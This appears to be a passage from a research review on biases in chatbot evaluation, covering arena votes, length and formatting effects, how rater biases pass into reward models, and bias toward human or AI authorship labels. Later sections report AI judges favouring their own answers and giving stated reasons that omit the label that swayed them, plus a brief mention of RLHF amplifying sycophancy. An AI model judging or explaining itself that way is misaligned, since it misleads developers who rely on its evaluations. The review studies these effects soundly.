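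Slow answers tend to be long or to come from models that reason at length, so comparing fast and slow answers directly would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how long each answer took relative to others of similar length from the same model in the same month. They also used the average delay that other visitors experienced with a model on a given day. When a company's servers are busy, its models answer everyone more slowly, whatever the question, so differences in this average have little to do with the answer being rated.

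Across 80,205 decisive votes, slower answers did not win detectably more or less often. When congestion caused the delay, the 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a win rate 5.4 points lower to one 1.4 points higher, so any net reward for waiting was small. Voters could still have favored answers that seemed more deliberate, with annoyance at the wait cancelling out that preference. Answers on congested days also contained slightly less visible reasoning, which might have lost them votes.

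By itself, the result counts against the simplest effort explanation, that voters prefer responses that take longer to appear. It is consistent with voters rewarding responses because they see the text appear gradually, however long that takes. It is equally consistent with voters preferring text that is easier to read, since text that arrives more slowly than people read is no easier to follow.

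Longer waits made visitors to compar:IA less likely to continue a conversation, an effect that did not show in their votes. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of the 324,029 conversations studied, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

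The researchers found that longer waits had a similar negative effect in WildChat, a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. Users sent another message after 39.2% of 4.4 million replies. The congestion estimate implies that doubling the median wait of 6 seconds would lower that share by about 1.1 percentage points. The effect was clearer for later replies and older models than for first replies and GPT-4-generation models, where it could have been zero.

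A person may stop asking because they have what they need, so fewer follow-up questions don't prove dissatisfaction. But the result identifies an effect of delay that arena votes miss. If both answers are slow, the delay can't decide which one wins, even though the visitor still has to wait.

### What the replay effect would do to a ranking

Arenas usually convert votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale used in chess. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the formula for their own analysis of compar:IA votes:

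rating = 1000 + 400 × β ÷ ln(10)

Here β is a model's estimated strength in log-odds. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a decisive vote, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of decisive votes.

The log-odds of 57% are 0.28 and those of 29% are −0.90. The difference is 1.18, or about 204 points by the formula. By this estimate, showing the same text all at once instead of streaming it has the same effect on votes as replacing the model with one rated roughly 200 points lower.

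Only about 7% of first answers in the period were replays, and the draw applied to every model, so no model on compar:IA actually lost 200 points this way. A loss that large would have required the site to replay all of one model's answers and none of its opponents'. If the site had replayed one model's answers at the 7% rate and none of its rivals', that model's share of decisive votes would have fallen by about 1.8 percentage points, which is about 13 rating points for a model with a near-even record.

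The conversion is rough for other reasons too. The two percentages are averages over many texts and opponents, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. The site could also replay answers only to recently asked prompts, and ten prompts account for 62% of the answers it could have replayed. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, where the two models may say nearly the same thing and voters have little besides the display to judge by. However, the penalty was no smaller among longer answers, and may have been larger.

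### Length and formatting as signs of effort

Arenas can display every answer the same way, but the answers still differ in length. A long answer with headings, lists and bold type would take a person more work to write than two plain sentences. If voters assume the same of chatbots, length and formatting will suggest effort to them even when the models are anonymous.

Zilinskas and colleagues examined 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations and analyzed only the text on screen when the visitor voted. They first added differences in formatting to the usual model of wins and losses, then differences in length and in measures of language such as readability. For each feature, the table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it scored one standard deviation above its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers.

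| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because these features appear together. Long answers have more headings and lists, so we can't tell precisely from the votes which of these features people liked. In the full analysis, length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The effects are modest. Odds 11% above even mean a 52.6% win rate, or about 18 rating points.

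Small advantages can still change the rankings considerably when many models have similar scores. In the full analysis, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places after the researchers adjusted for presentation. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th before the site adjusted for length and formatting, and first afterward.

Crowdworkers also favour longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. People also tended to describe longer answers as more factual and informative, but this description had almost no link with the density of numbers and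 names, which the researchers used as a rough measure of informativeness.

A longer answer may contain more of what the person wanted, so these raters did not necessarily mistake length for effort and effort for accuracy. In written feedback, about 24% of PRISM participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This looks like a preference about length itself, which people can hold without any belief about how hard the model worked.

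Better models may format their answers more clearly, in which case adjusting for formatting removes some of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with a broad index of model capabilities. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language too lowered it to 0.635. If voters' preference for presentation were only bias, these adjustments should have raised the correlation. But the comparison covers only 38 models, and the differences could be due to chance.

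One pattern does resemble a shortcut. In the full analysis, bold text went with 15.8% higher odds when visitors voted after a single question, but only 3.1% after a longer conversation. Visitors who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look, as Kruger and colleagues' participants relied less on the hours the armour was said to have taken when they had a sharp photograph of it. But visitors choose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have differed from the rest and asked different questions. Bold text also helps readers find the main point, so visitors may prefer it even if it doesn't suggest effort to them.

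Added length doesn't seem to keep helping an answer, though the effort explanation predicts that it should. On compar:IA, extra length went with a much larger advantage among short answers than among long ones. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building and evaluating Chinese reward models, reports that its human annotators favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. Supporters of the effort explanation can plausibly reply that padding stops looking like work once people notice it, but this again allows the explanation to fit either result.

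### What a reward model can learn

Votes affect training through the reward model, which learns to predict them from the prompt and the text of each answer. It has no information about how the text appeared on the rater's screen. This limits what the replay effect could do to training.

Suppose that A would beat B in 73% of votes if both streamed, and that the site always replays one of the two at random, which lowers that response's log-odds of winning by 1.18. A then wins 90% of votes when B is the replay and 45% when A is, or 68% on average. The reward model will learn that people prefer A, but it will underestimate by how much. A random display effect makes preference data noisier without favouring any kind of text. The effect could favour one kind if display were correlated with style, for instance if a fast model also had a recognisable way of writing.

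Length and formatting are in the text, so a reward model can learn them directly. If raters favor long answers because they seem to have taken more effort, a reward model that predicts their votes well will also score long answers higher. The model cannot separate this bias from a real preference for detail.

By contrast, a constant deduction for AI authorship can't enter the reward model, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But if the data include human-written answers that raters recognise and favour, the reward model can learn the features raters recognised them by, and training will then make the language model sound more human.

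Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how a shared influence on raters would pass through each stage. They focus on distress, suggesting that people who work for long periods with disturbing material may start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it has happened to preference raters. But their equations apply to any influence that pushes votes in a consistent direction, including a belief about effort.

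If a share f of votes moves by δ in favour of one kind of answer, its average chance of winning rises from p to p + f × δ. The reward model then gives it this much extra reward:

extra reward = ln[(p + fδ) ÷ (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

In their example, a fifth of votes move by 15 points, which raises an even chance to 53% and adds 0.12 to the reward. Collecting more votes does not remove the extra reward, because the new votes have the same bias.

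Training then makes high-reward answers more common, subject to a penalty of strength λ for departing from the model's starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of producing the favoured answer rather than the other one are multiplied by:

exp(extra reward ÷ λ)

The result depends heavily on λ. These values are only examples:

| Penalty strength λ | Change in the odds of the favoured answer |
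|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.13 |
| 0.1 | × 3.3 |
| 0.05 | × 11 |

A bias of three percentage points in the votes can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the model starts out giving a long answer and an equally good short one equally often. After training with λ at 0.1, it gives the long one 77% of the time.

In real training, a reward model has to fit many kinds of comparison at once, so it may learn less of the bias than the formula implies, and optimisation never quite reaches the ideal. Developers who know about a length bias can also correct for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the same process for answers that agree with the user. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average, which depends on the average bias in raters' choices. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with unusually high rewards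 can reverse the direction of the change. The direction of a bias in the votes is therefore a good but fallible guide to what training will do.

How strongly people favor longer answers in actual training data is less clear. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose in its data were only slightly longer than those they rejected, and length alone had limited influence on preference.

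### How settled are raters' preferences?

A belief about effort can influence a rating more if the rater has no firm opinion of the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no firm opinion. They looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One participant saw the same chatbot greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

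They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different technical language.

Much of this could be carelessness, which would average out over enough people, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated requests as 13.2 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this link may come from the limits of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and will look both severe and consistent. The finding doesn't show which raters are right, but it does show that the choice of raters can change the verdict.

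Psychologists have long argued that people without a settled opinion form one on the spot from whatever stands out. An answer's length and the sight of its text gradually appearing both stand out. But unstable ratings show only that such influences are possible. For example, a rater who gives the same greeting 10 and then 100 hasn't changed her mind about how much work it took, so something else must explain the difference.

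No published study appears to have compared paid training raters' choices with their stated beliefs about how much effort each answer took or whether a human wrote it. PRISM asked participants why they chose an answer, but offered only seven reasons, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and effort was not one of them.

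## Whether hiding the author protects evaluation studies

When researchers remove authorship labels, raters can still form their own beliefs about who wrote a text. For example, a rater can read an unlabelled poem and decide that a machine wrote it.

How much this distorts a comparison depends on which works raters suspect. Suppose they take d points off any work they believe is AI-made. Let a be the share of the AI works they judge to be AI, and b the share of the human works. If each gap is the AI average minus the human average, then:

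measured gap = gap in quality − d × (a − b)

The leak in a blind study is a − b, where a is the share of AI works that raters suspect are AI-made and b is the share of human works they suspect. If raters suspect both kinds equally often, the leak is zero and the comparison is fair, even if half the guesses are wrong. If they recognise every work correctly, the leak is 1 and the study gives the same result as one with true labels. In Haverals and Martin's blind study, 55.3% of readers' choices went to GPT-4, but that result is fair only if the leak was small.

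### A blind test of poetry

In 2024 Porter and Machery published a widely reported comparison of poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. In one experiment, people judged whether each poem was written by AI or by a person. Dibia (2026) reports in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. According to a Nature Asia press release, 696 people in the other experiment rated poems on 14 characteristics, such as beauty and rhythm. People who were told that AI wrote the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 characteristics than people who were told that humans did, regardless of who actually wrote them. A third group was told nothing about the authors and preferred the AI's poems.

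*Beauty Is Human* re-examines that third group. On a seven-point quality scale, the group rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18. They judged 39% of ChatGPT's poems and 45% of the human poems to be AI-written, so the leak was −6 percentage points, and any penalty for suspected AI authorship would have slightly helped ChatGPT.

The leak can't have helped ChatGPT much. Readers rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they judged it human than when they judged it AI-written. Even if the belief caused that whole difference, a leak of −6 percentage points would have added only about 0.05 points to ChatGPT's lead of 1.12.

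Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports the researchers' best guess, which was that readers liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two views are compatible, because hiding the author can stop readers from marking a poem down for its origin but doesn't make them good judges of poetry.

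### Who can recognise AI writing?

Most people are bad at telling AI text from human text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes several studies in which people performed close to chance, including one where academic reviewers often misjudged who had written research abstracts. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for news, based on 2,318 judgements of text written by people and by six families of models.

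People who regularly write with AI can be far better at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by AI, and half of them were. Four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing performed close to chance. Five heavy users caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch, and their majority vote was wrong only once across all 300 articles. The heavy users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone.

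The group had only five people, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled an early volunteer who had done very well. Their skill at spotting AI text also didn't always carry over to a new model. One of the five identified only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had written to sound more human.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested more recent models. Readers spotted 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a small Google model. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't reliably make their posts harder to spot.

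Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, asked 1,146 raters to guess who had written short pieces describing an invention or a future city. The pieces came from ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard and 1,250 Americans, some of whom had a chatbot's help. The researchers told raters that some pieces came from AI and offered a bonus for identifying at least 15 of 20 correctly. The table compares how much the texts in these studies revealed about who wrote them.

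| Raters and material | AI works judged AI | Human works judged AI | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry readers (*Beauty Is Human*) | 39% | 45% | −6 points |
| Bohren's raters, Bard's pieces | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Russell's non-experts, first batch | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| LinkedIn readers | 43% | 22% | 21 points |
| Bohren's raters, ChatGPT's pieces | 61% | 37% | 24 points |
| Russell's heavy users, first batch | 93% | 4% | 89 points |

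With a leak of 89 points, hiding the author has almost no effect. Raj and colleagues measured an average penalty of about 0.33 points with labels. If Russell's heavy users shared that penalty, 0.29 points of it would remain in a blind study. Recruiting raters for their experience with AI may therefore make a study less blind than recruiting from the general public.

Raters who can't recognize AI writing themselves may still learn what the researcher meant to hide, because an online worker can paste an unlabelled story into a chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave chatbots one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and mislabelled one of 9,687 human texts as AI. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well for under three cents a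 text.

### Does suspicion lower the score, or does a low score raise suspicion?

Bohren's raters also scored each piece from 0 to 10. To account for differences in quality, the researchers subtracted the piece's average score from a separate group who didn't know AI was involved. After this adjustment, raters gave pieces they believed to be AI-written 0.11 points less for creativity and 0.21 less for usefulness. These differences are small compared with ChatGPT's lead of about 1.9 points over unaided humans for creativity.

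Bohren and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the guess, but a rater's dislike could instead have led to the guess, because their adjustment accounts for a piece's general quality but not for one rater's reaction to it. A rater who finds a description of a floating city duller than others do will score it below its average, and may then decide that a machine must have written it.

The poetry data have the same problem. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the reader was 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human. That sounds like evidence that liking a poem affects the guess, whereas the 0.89-point difference sounds like evidence that the guess affects liking. In fact both numbers describe one association:

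0.89 × variance of guesses = 0.115 × variance of ratings = covariance of guesses and ratings

(The variances are those left after allowing for differences between readers and between poems.) Nothing in the association indicates which came first.

Porter and Machery suggested that readers may like a poem first and then guess who wrote it. Readers expect to prefer human poems, so they take a poem they find easy to follow for a human one. The same could have happened in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poems. Readers rated how much sense a poem made at 2.4 on average when they believed a person had written it and 1.3 when they believed AI had. The paper attributes this difference to a bias about authorship but acknowledges that disliking a poem could have led readers to suspect AI. The second explanation seems more natural for this rating,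 since readers would readily blame a machine for a poem that makes no sense.

Outside the laboratory, some people use "AI-generated" simply as an insult. Dibia analysed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books one to three stars. About 4% alleged AI authorship, and these complained more about shallow content than the others did. Some reviewers had evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing.

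A common response is to adjust for quality statistically. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that university admissions staff gave much lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-generated. After adjusting for machine-scored quality, the applicant's background and whether AI had really written the essay, the researchers concluded that the pattern fits a penalty for AI writing. The adjustment helps only to the extent that the machine's scores capture what the staff disliked. If an essay was boring in a way the machine's scores didn't reflect, that could still explain both its low score from staff and the suspicion that AI wrote it.

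Readers don't always suspect that writing they dislike is by AI, though. In Bohren's study, Bard's pieces scored lowest but passed as human as often as the human-written ones. ChatGPT's pieces scored much higher, yet raters suspected them most. On LinkedIn, readers trusted Gemma's posts less than Claude's but also suspected them less, so suspicion can't be why they trusted Gemma's less.

### Changing suspicion at random

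To find out whether suspicion lowers scores, researchers can raise or lower it at random and see whether the scores follow. Two groups rate the same works, and something unrelated to quality makes one group more suspicious. If suspicion affects scores only through what raters believe about each work, then:

effect of believing that AI wrote a work = change in average score ÷ change in the share of works judged AI

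If people suspect AI only because they dislike a work, the suspicious group will attribute more works to AI but give the same scores on average. If believing that a poem is AI-written lowers its score by 0.89 points, raising the share of poems believed to be AI-written by 40 percentage points should lower the average score by about 0.36.

Bohren and colleagues came close to running this test. They randomly chose which raters to tell that some pieces were by AI. The informed raters scored the same pieces for creativity only 0.02 points lower than raters who were not told, but the study was too small to show whether suspicion lowers ratings. The informed raters judged about 44% of the pieces to be AI. If each such belief lowered the score by 0.11 points, and nobody in the other group suspected AI, the average should have fallen by only 0.05. The standard error was roughly 0.07, so the result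 is as consistent with a drop of 0.05 as with no drop. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take around 17,000 raters in each group.

Mentioning AI may also change scores in other ways, for example by making people read more carefully. To control for this, researchers could mention AI to everyone, telling one group that few of the works are by AI and the other that most are. They could do this truthfully by giving the groups different mixtures of works and comparing scores only for the works that both groups saw. The other works would need to be about equally good in both mixtures, since raters might otherwise score the shared works differently by contrast.

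### Looking human and being preferred

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, annotators usually preferred the AI's answer but judged the real user's answer more human. Zhang and colleagues conclude that looking human and being preferred are different things.

Raters' judgments of which answer is better and which looks more human are different but related. The paper gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose different answers on the two questions, and from this one can work out how often the majority preferred the AI's answer when it looked more human and when it didn't. The researchers tried three ways of producing AI answers.

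| How the AI answer was produced | Preferred when it looked more human | Preferred when it looked less human |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt alone | 7 of 9 | 74 of 125 |
| With a real answer as an example | 29 of 34 | 56 of 100 |
| Rewritten to remove over-explanation | 36 of 41 | 53 of 91 |

Overall, the AI's answer won 86% of the pairs in which it looked more human and 58% of the others. This gap could arise because annotators penalised answers that seemed machine-written, or because they assumed that the answer they liked had a human author. Even when the AI's answer looked less human, it won more often than not.

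Asking both questions on one page could have distorted the link between the answers in either direction. Annotators who had just ticked "more human" may have ticked the same answer again to seem consistent, which would strengthen the link. But they were instructed to treat the judgements as separate, and some may have tried to show that they could, which would weaken it. The first question also raised the subject of AI authorship with people who might not have thought about it. Giving a random subset of annotators only the preference question would show how much the first question affected preferences.

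### Anonymous models and stricter voters

Anonymity is imperfect in arenas too. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, and earlier researchers found that software can often recognise a model from the style of its answers. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A voter who recognises a favourite model can vote for it because of its reputation.

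Even perfect anonymity wouldn't stop voters' expectations from changing. In their study of rising standards on Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues describe a voter who has a minimum acceptable quality, r, and sees answers of quality q_A and q_B:

the voter rejects both answers if the larger of q_A and q_B is below r

Hiding the models' names prevents their reputations from affecting q_A and q_B, but r still comes from the voters. If r rises, voters reject more answers even when the models haven't changed.

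This fits the votes, in which the share of "both are bad" rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024 across fourteen pairs of unchanged models that were often compared in both years. The share rose in every pair. Individual voters who were active for at least a month became stricter by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who joined later were also more likely to reject the same pair with their first vote. The rise persisted after the researchers accounted for harder prompts and changes to the website. They identified voters by network address, which doesn't track individuals exactly, and they couldn't tell whether voters were demanding more or noticing more flaws.

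Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved so much that an average late model would be expected to score 78% against an average early one. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so looking at rejections alone would have missed much of this progress.

An evaluation study has the same problem if it compares this year's blind scores for a model with last year's scores for human writers. Collecting both sets of scores from the same people at the same time avoids this. When that isn't possible, researchers can include some unchanged works or models in every round and subtract any shift in their scores from the other results. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen unchanged models, estimating the shift for each from votes on the others. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19.

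### Checking whether blinding held

After the last rating, researchers should ask raters who they think made each work and how sure they are. It helps if the first question doesn't mention AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared passages of moral reasoning by people and by a computer, and then said who they thought had written them. Only seven (2.5%) suggested AI, while 153 said undergraduates. An open question shows whether raters suspected AI unprompted, while a direct guess about each work shows whether they could have recognised it if they had thought about it.

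The share of correct guesses is a poor test on its own. If 90% of the works are by humans, a rater who always answers "human" will be right 90% of the time without recognising anything, and LinkedIn readers did lean towards that answer. The leak avoids this problem because it is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer, but measuring it precisely takes many guesses. With 100 guesses about each kind of work, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and it is wider if only a few people made all the guesses.

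Raters' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Russell's non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the heavy users' 4.39, although they were barely better than chance. Confidence is still useful for judging how strongly beliefs could have affected the scores, because a rater who is sure that a machine wrote a story may mark it down whether or not that is true.

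Dropping the raters who guessed correctly and analysing the rest as though they had been blind can distort the results more than the leak itself. Among the poetry readers, it would remove those who judged an AI poem to be AI, who tended to like it less, and those who judged a human poem to be human, who tended to like it more. Because ratings differed by 0.89 points between the two kinds of guess, ChatGPT's lead would grow by about 0.84 points, whether the guesses affected how much readers liked the poems or the liking affected the guesses.

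It is safer to keep all raters in the analysis, report how well they could tell AI texts from human ones, and multiply that by a plausible penalty for believed AI authorship to see whether the bias could change the result. It could not for the poems or Bohren's creative pieces. Where it could, as when raters recognise nearly every AI text, balanced false labels may be better than no labels.

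## Whether AI judges avoid the bias

Developers and researchers often use AI judges in place of people because they are faster and cheaper, but this does not remove attribution bias. In most experiments that change only the label on the work, the AI judges' verdicts change.

Haverals and Martin gave thirteen language models from eight companies the same task as their human readers, choosing which of two versions of Queneau's bus story better fitted a style. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people, and every model shifted more than the human average. The results were similar with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so respect for Queneau's name can't explain them.

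In a second experiment, fourteen models each wrote versions of the thirty styles and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4's writing.

The online workers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment shifted by 32 to 37 points when they compared ordinary texts such as news summaries, about as much as the AI judges did here. These figures therefore don't show that AI judges are always more biased than people.

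### Reversed choices and reversed reasons

The second experiment produced 5,846 cases in which the same model compared the same two texts under true and swapped labels. The model reversed its choice in 32.5% of them. If x is the percentage of cases in which the choice moved towards the text labeled human, and y the percentage in which it moved the other way, then approximately:

x + y = 32.5 and x − y = 25.8, so x ≈ 29 and y ≈ 3

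About nine in ten reversals favored the human label. Haverals and Martin ran the models at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from their answers, so chance probably explains few of the reversals.

The models' stated reasons changed with the labels too. GPT-4o Mini compared two versions of the story in Cockney dialect, one by Queneau in translation and one by the AI model Llama 4 Maverick. When the labels were correct, it chose Queneau's version and praised its spellings and slang as "a vibrant and lively representation of Cockney speech". When the labels were swapped, it chose Llama's version and called Queneau's "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow".

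The reasons an AI judge gives for a choice may not reveal that a label influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of human-written texts with made-up labels. For short stories, swapping "human author" and "large language model" moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Neither model ever mentioned a label in its reasons, which cited only qualities such as clarity and fluency. The models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how they reached the choice.

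### When the label matters less

Marioriyad and colleagues found much smaller shifts of 4 and 6 points when the texts were answers to factual questions. They tested only 100 pairs of answers, so shifts that small could be due to chance.

The clearest exception is the study by Nahar and colleagues, in which three AI models also rated the logic of the news comments. The labels that had swayed people's ratings of flawed comments made no clear difference to the models' ratings.

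The models were, however, worse at telling sound comments from flawed ones than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than flawed ones on the five-point scale, while the gap was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this measure, all three models did better than people who saw a human label, whose gap was about 0.5. Hiding the label from people may have worked better than replacing them with models.

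AI judges can also favor both the human label and the AI's text. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated how much they trusted answers to health questions. All eight rated the same answer higher when it was labelled as human. They also rated GPT-4o's answers higher than those by human professionals, whatever the label. The forty people in the study showed the same pattern. When the labels were true, they rated GPT-4o's answers at 3.78 out of 5 and the professionals' at 3.67, so a study that used only true labels would have found no sign of a bias against the AI label.

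The newest judges tested are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked them to score writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". On ninety AI-written texts, all three gave slightly lower scores when the filename contained an AI's name instead of a person's. On four documents that Popov wrote without AI, an AI's name lowered the average scores from GPT and Gemini but raised those from Claude.

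| Study | Judges tested | Effect of an AI label compared with a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Thirteen models available by mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 | Chosen 34.3 points less often |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen 4 to 22 points less often |
| Sun and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Lower trust from all eight |
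| Nahar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No clear difference |
| Popov, AI-written texts | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 |

The last row does not prove that newer models are less biased. A filename is a weak label, since "from Claude" might mean only that Claude had edited the document. The judges also scored one text at a time, whereas the judges in the first row had to choose between two. Repeating the Queneau test with current models would give a fairer comparison.

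### A judge's own work

When every answer comes from an AI, a preference for human authors matters less than an AI judge's preference for its own answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on what causes this self-preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked sets of twenty story ingredients from the list. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. The researchers described each set to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not that was true.

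| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made no detectable difference. But the researchers had chosen pairs of selections that the judge scored about equally without labels, so any effect of the source had to be small. The unlabelled scores are a better test of whether judges prefer their own work. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found that judges favoured their own work by 0.18 points. This preference disappeared when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores.

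Compared with unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, averaged over the ten judges. A general dislike of AI work can't explain the difference, because both labels credit an AI.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the writing style and hid the names. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing ranks for the same answer:

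self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is three places. Writing better answers doesn't in itself raise a model's measured self-preference, because every judge ranks the same text.

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for the small model Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers showed the models' names on 200 of the questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know whether a model judged its own answers more accurately than its rivals did.

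### How both findings can hold

An AI judge can favor its own work because of the text's qualities or because of the authorship label. For example, a model that values long lists of possible diagnoses will tend to write them and to rank answers containing them highly, even without recognizing any as its own. This preference could produce the medical result even with the names hidden. It would have little effect in the story experiment, because the models wrote nothing and the researchers matched the selections for quality.

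It is harder to explain why showing the names didn't increase the preference in the medical study when the "own" label raised scores in the story experiment. Models may not always connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with themselves, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. The names may also have reminded judges of their rivals' reputations. And some judges' preference could hardly get stronger, since Claude Opus 5, for example, already ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. Ansari and colleagues didn't test these explanations. In a pilot with only 58 questions, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) also found mixed effects from revealing names.

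Popov tested the same judges for a preference for their own company's texts and for their own brand name. When the filename was neutral, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by its own company's models 0.34 points higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own company's 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own company's 0.28 points lower. The brand name had a smaller effect than the text on all three judges. Labeling those texts with the judge's own brand instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no detectable effect for Claude.

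A developer therefore can't compare its model fairly with a rival's just by hiding the names. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families, which should help because the judges' preferences for their own answers partly offset one another. But a mixed panel won't remove a bias that all its members share, such as the preference for human labels that all thirteen models showed in the Queneau test.

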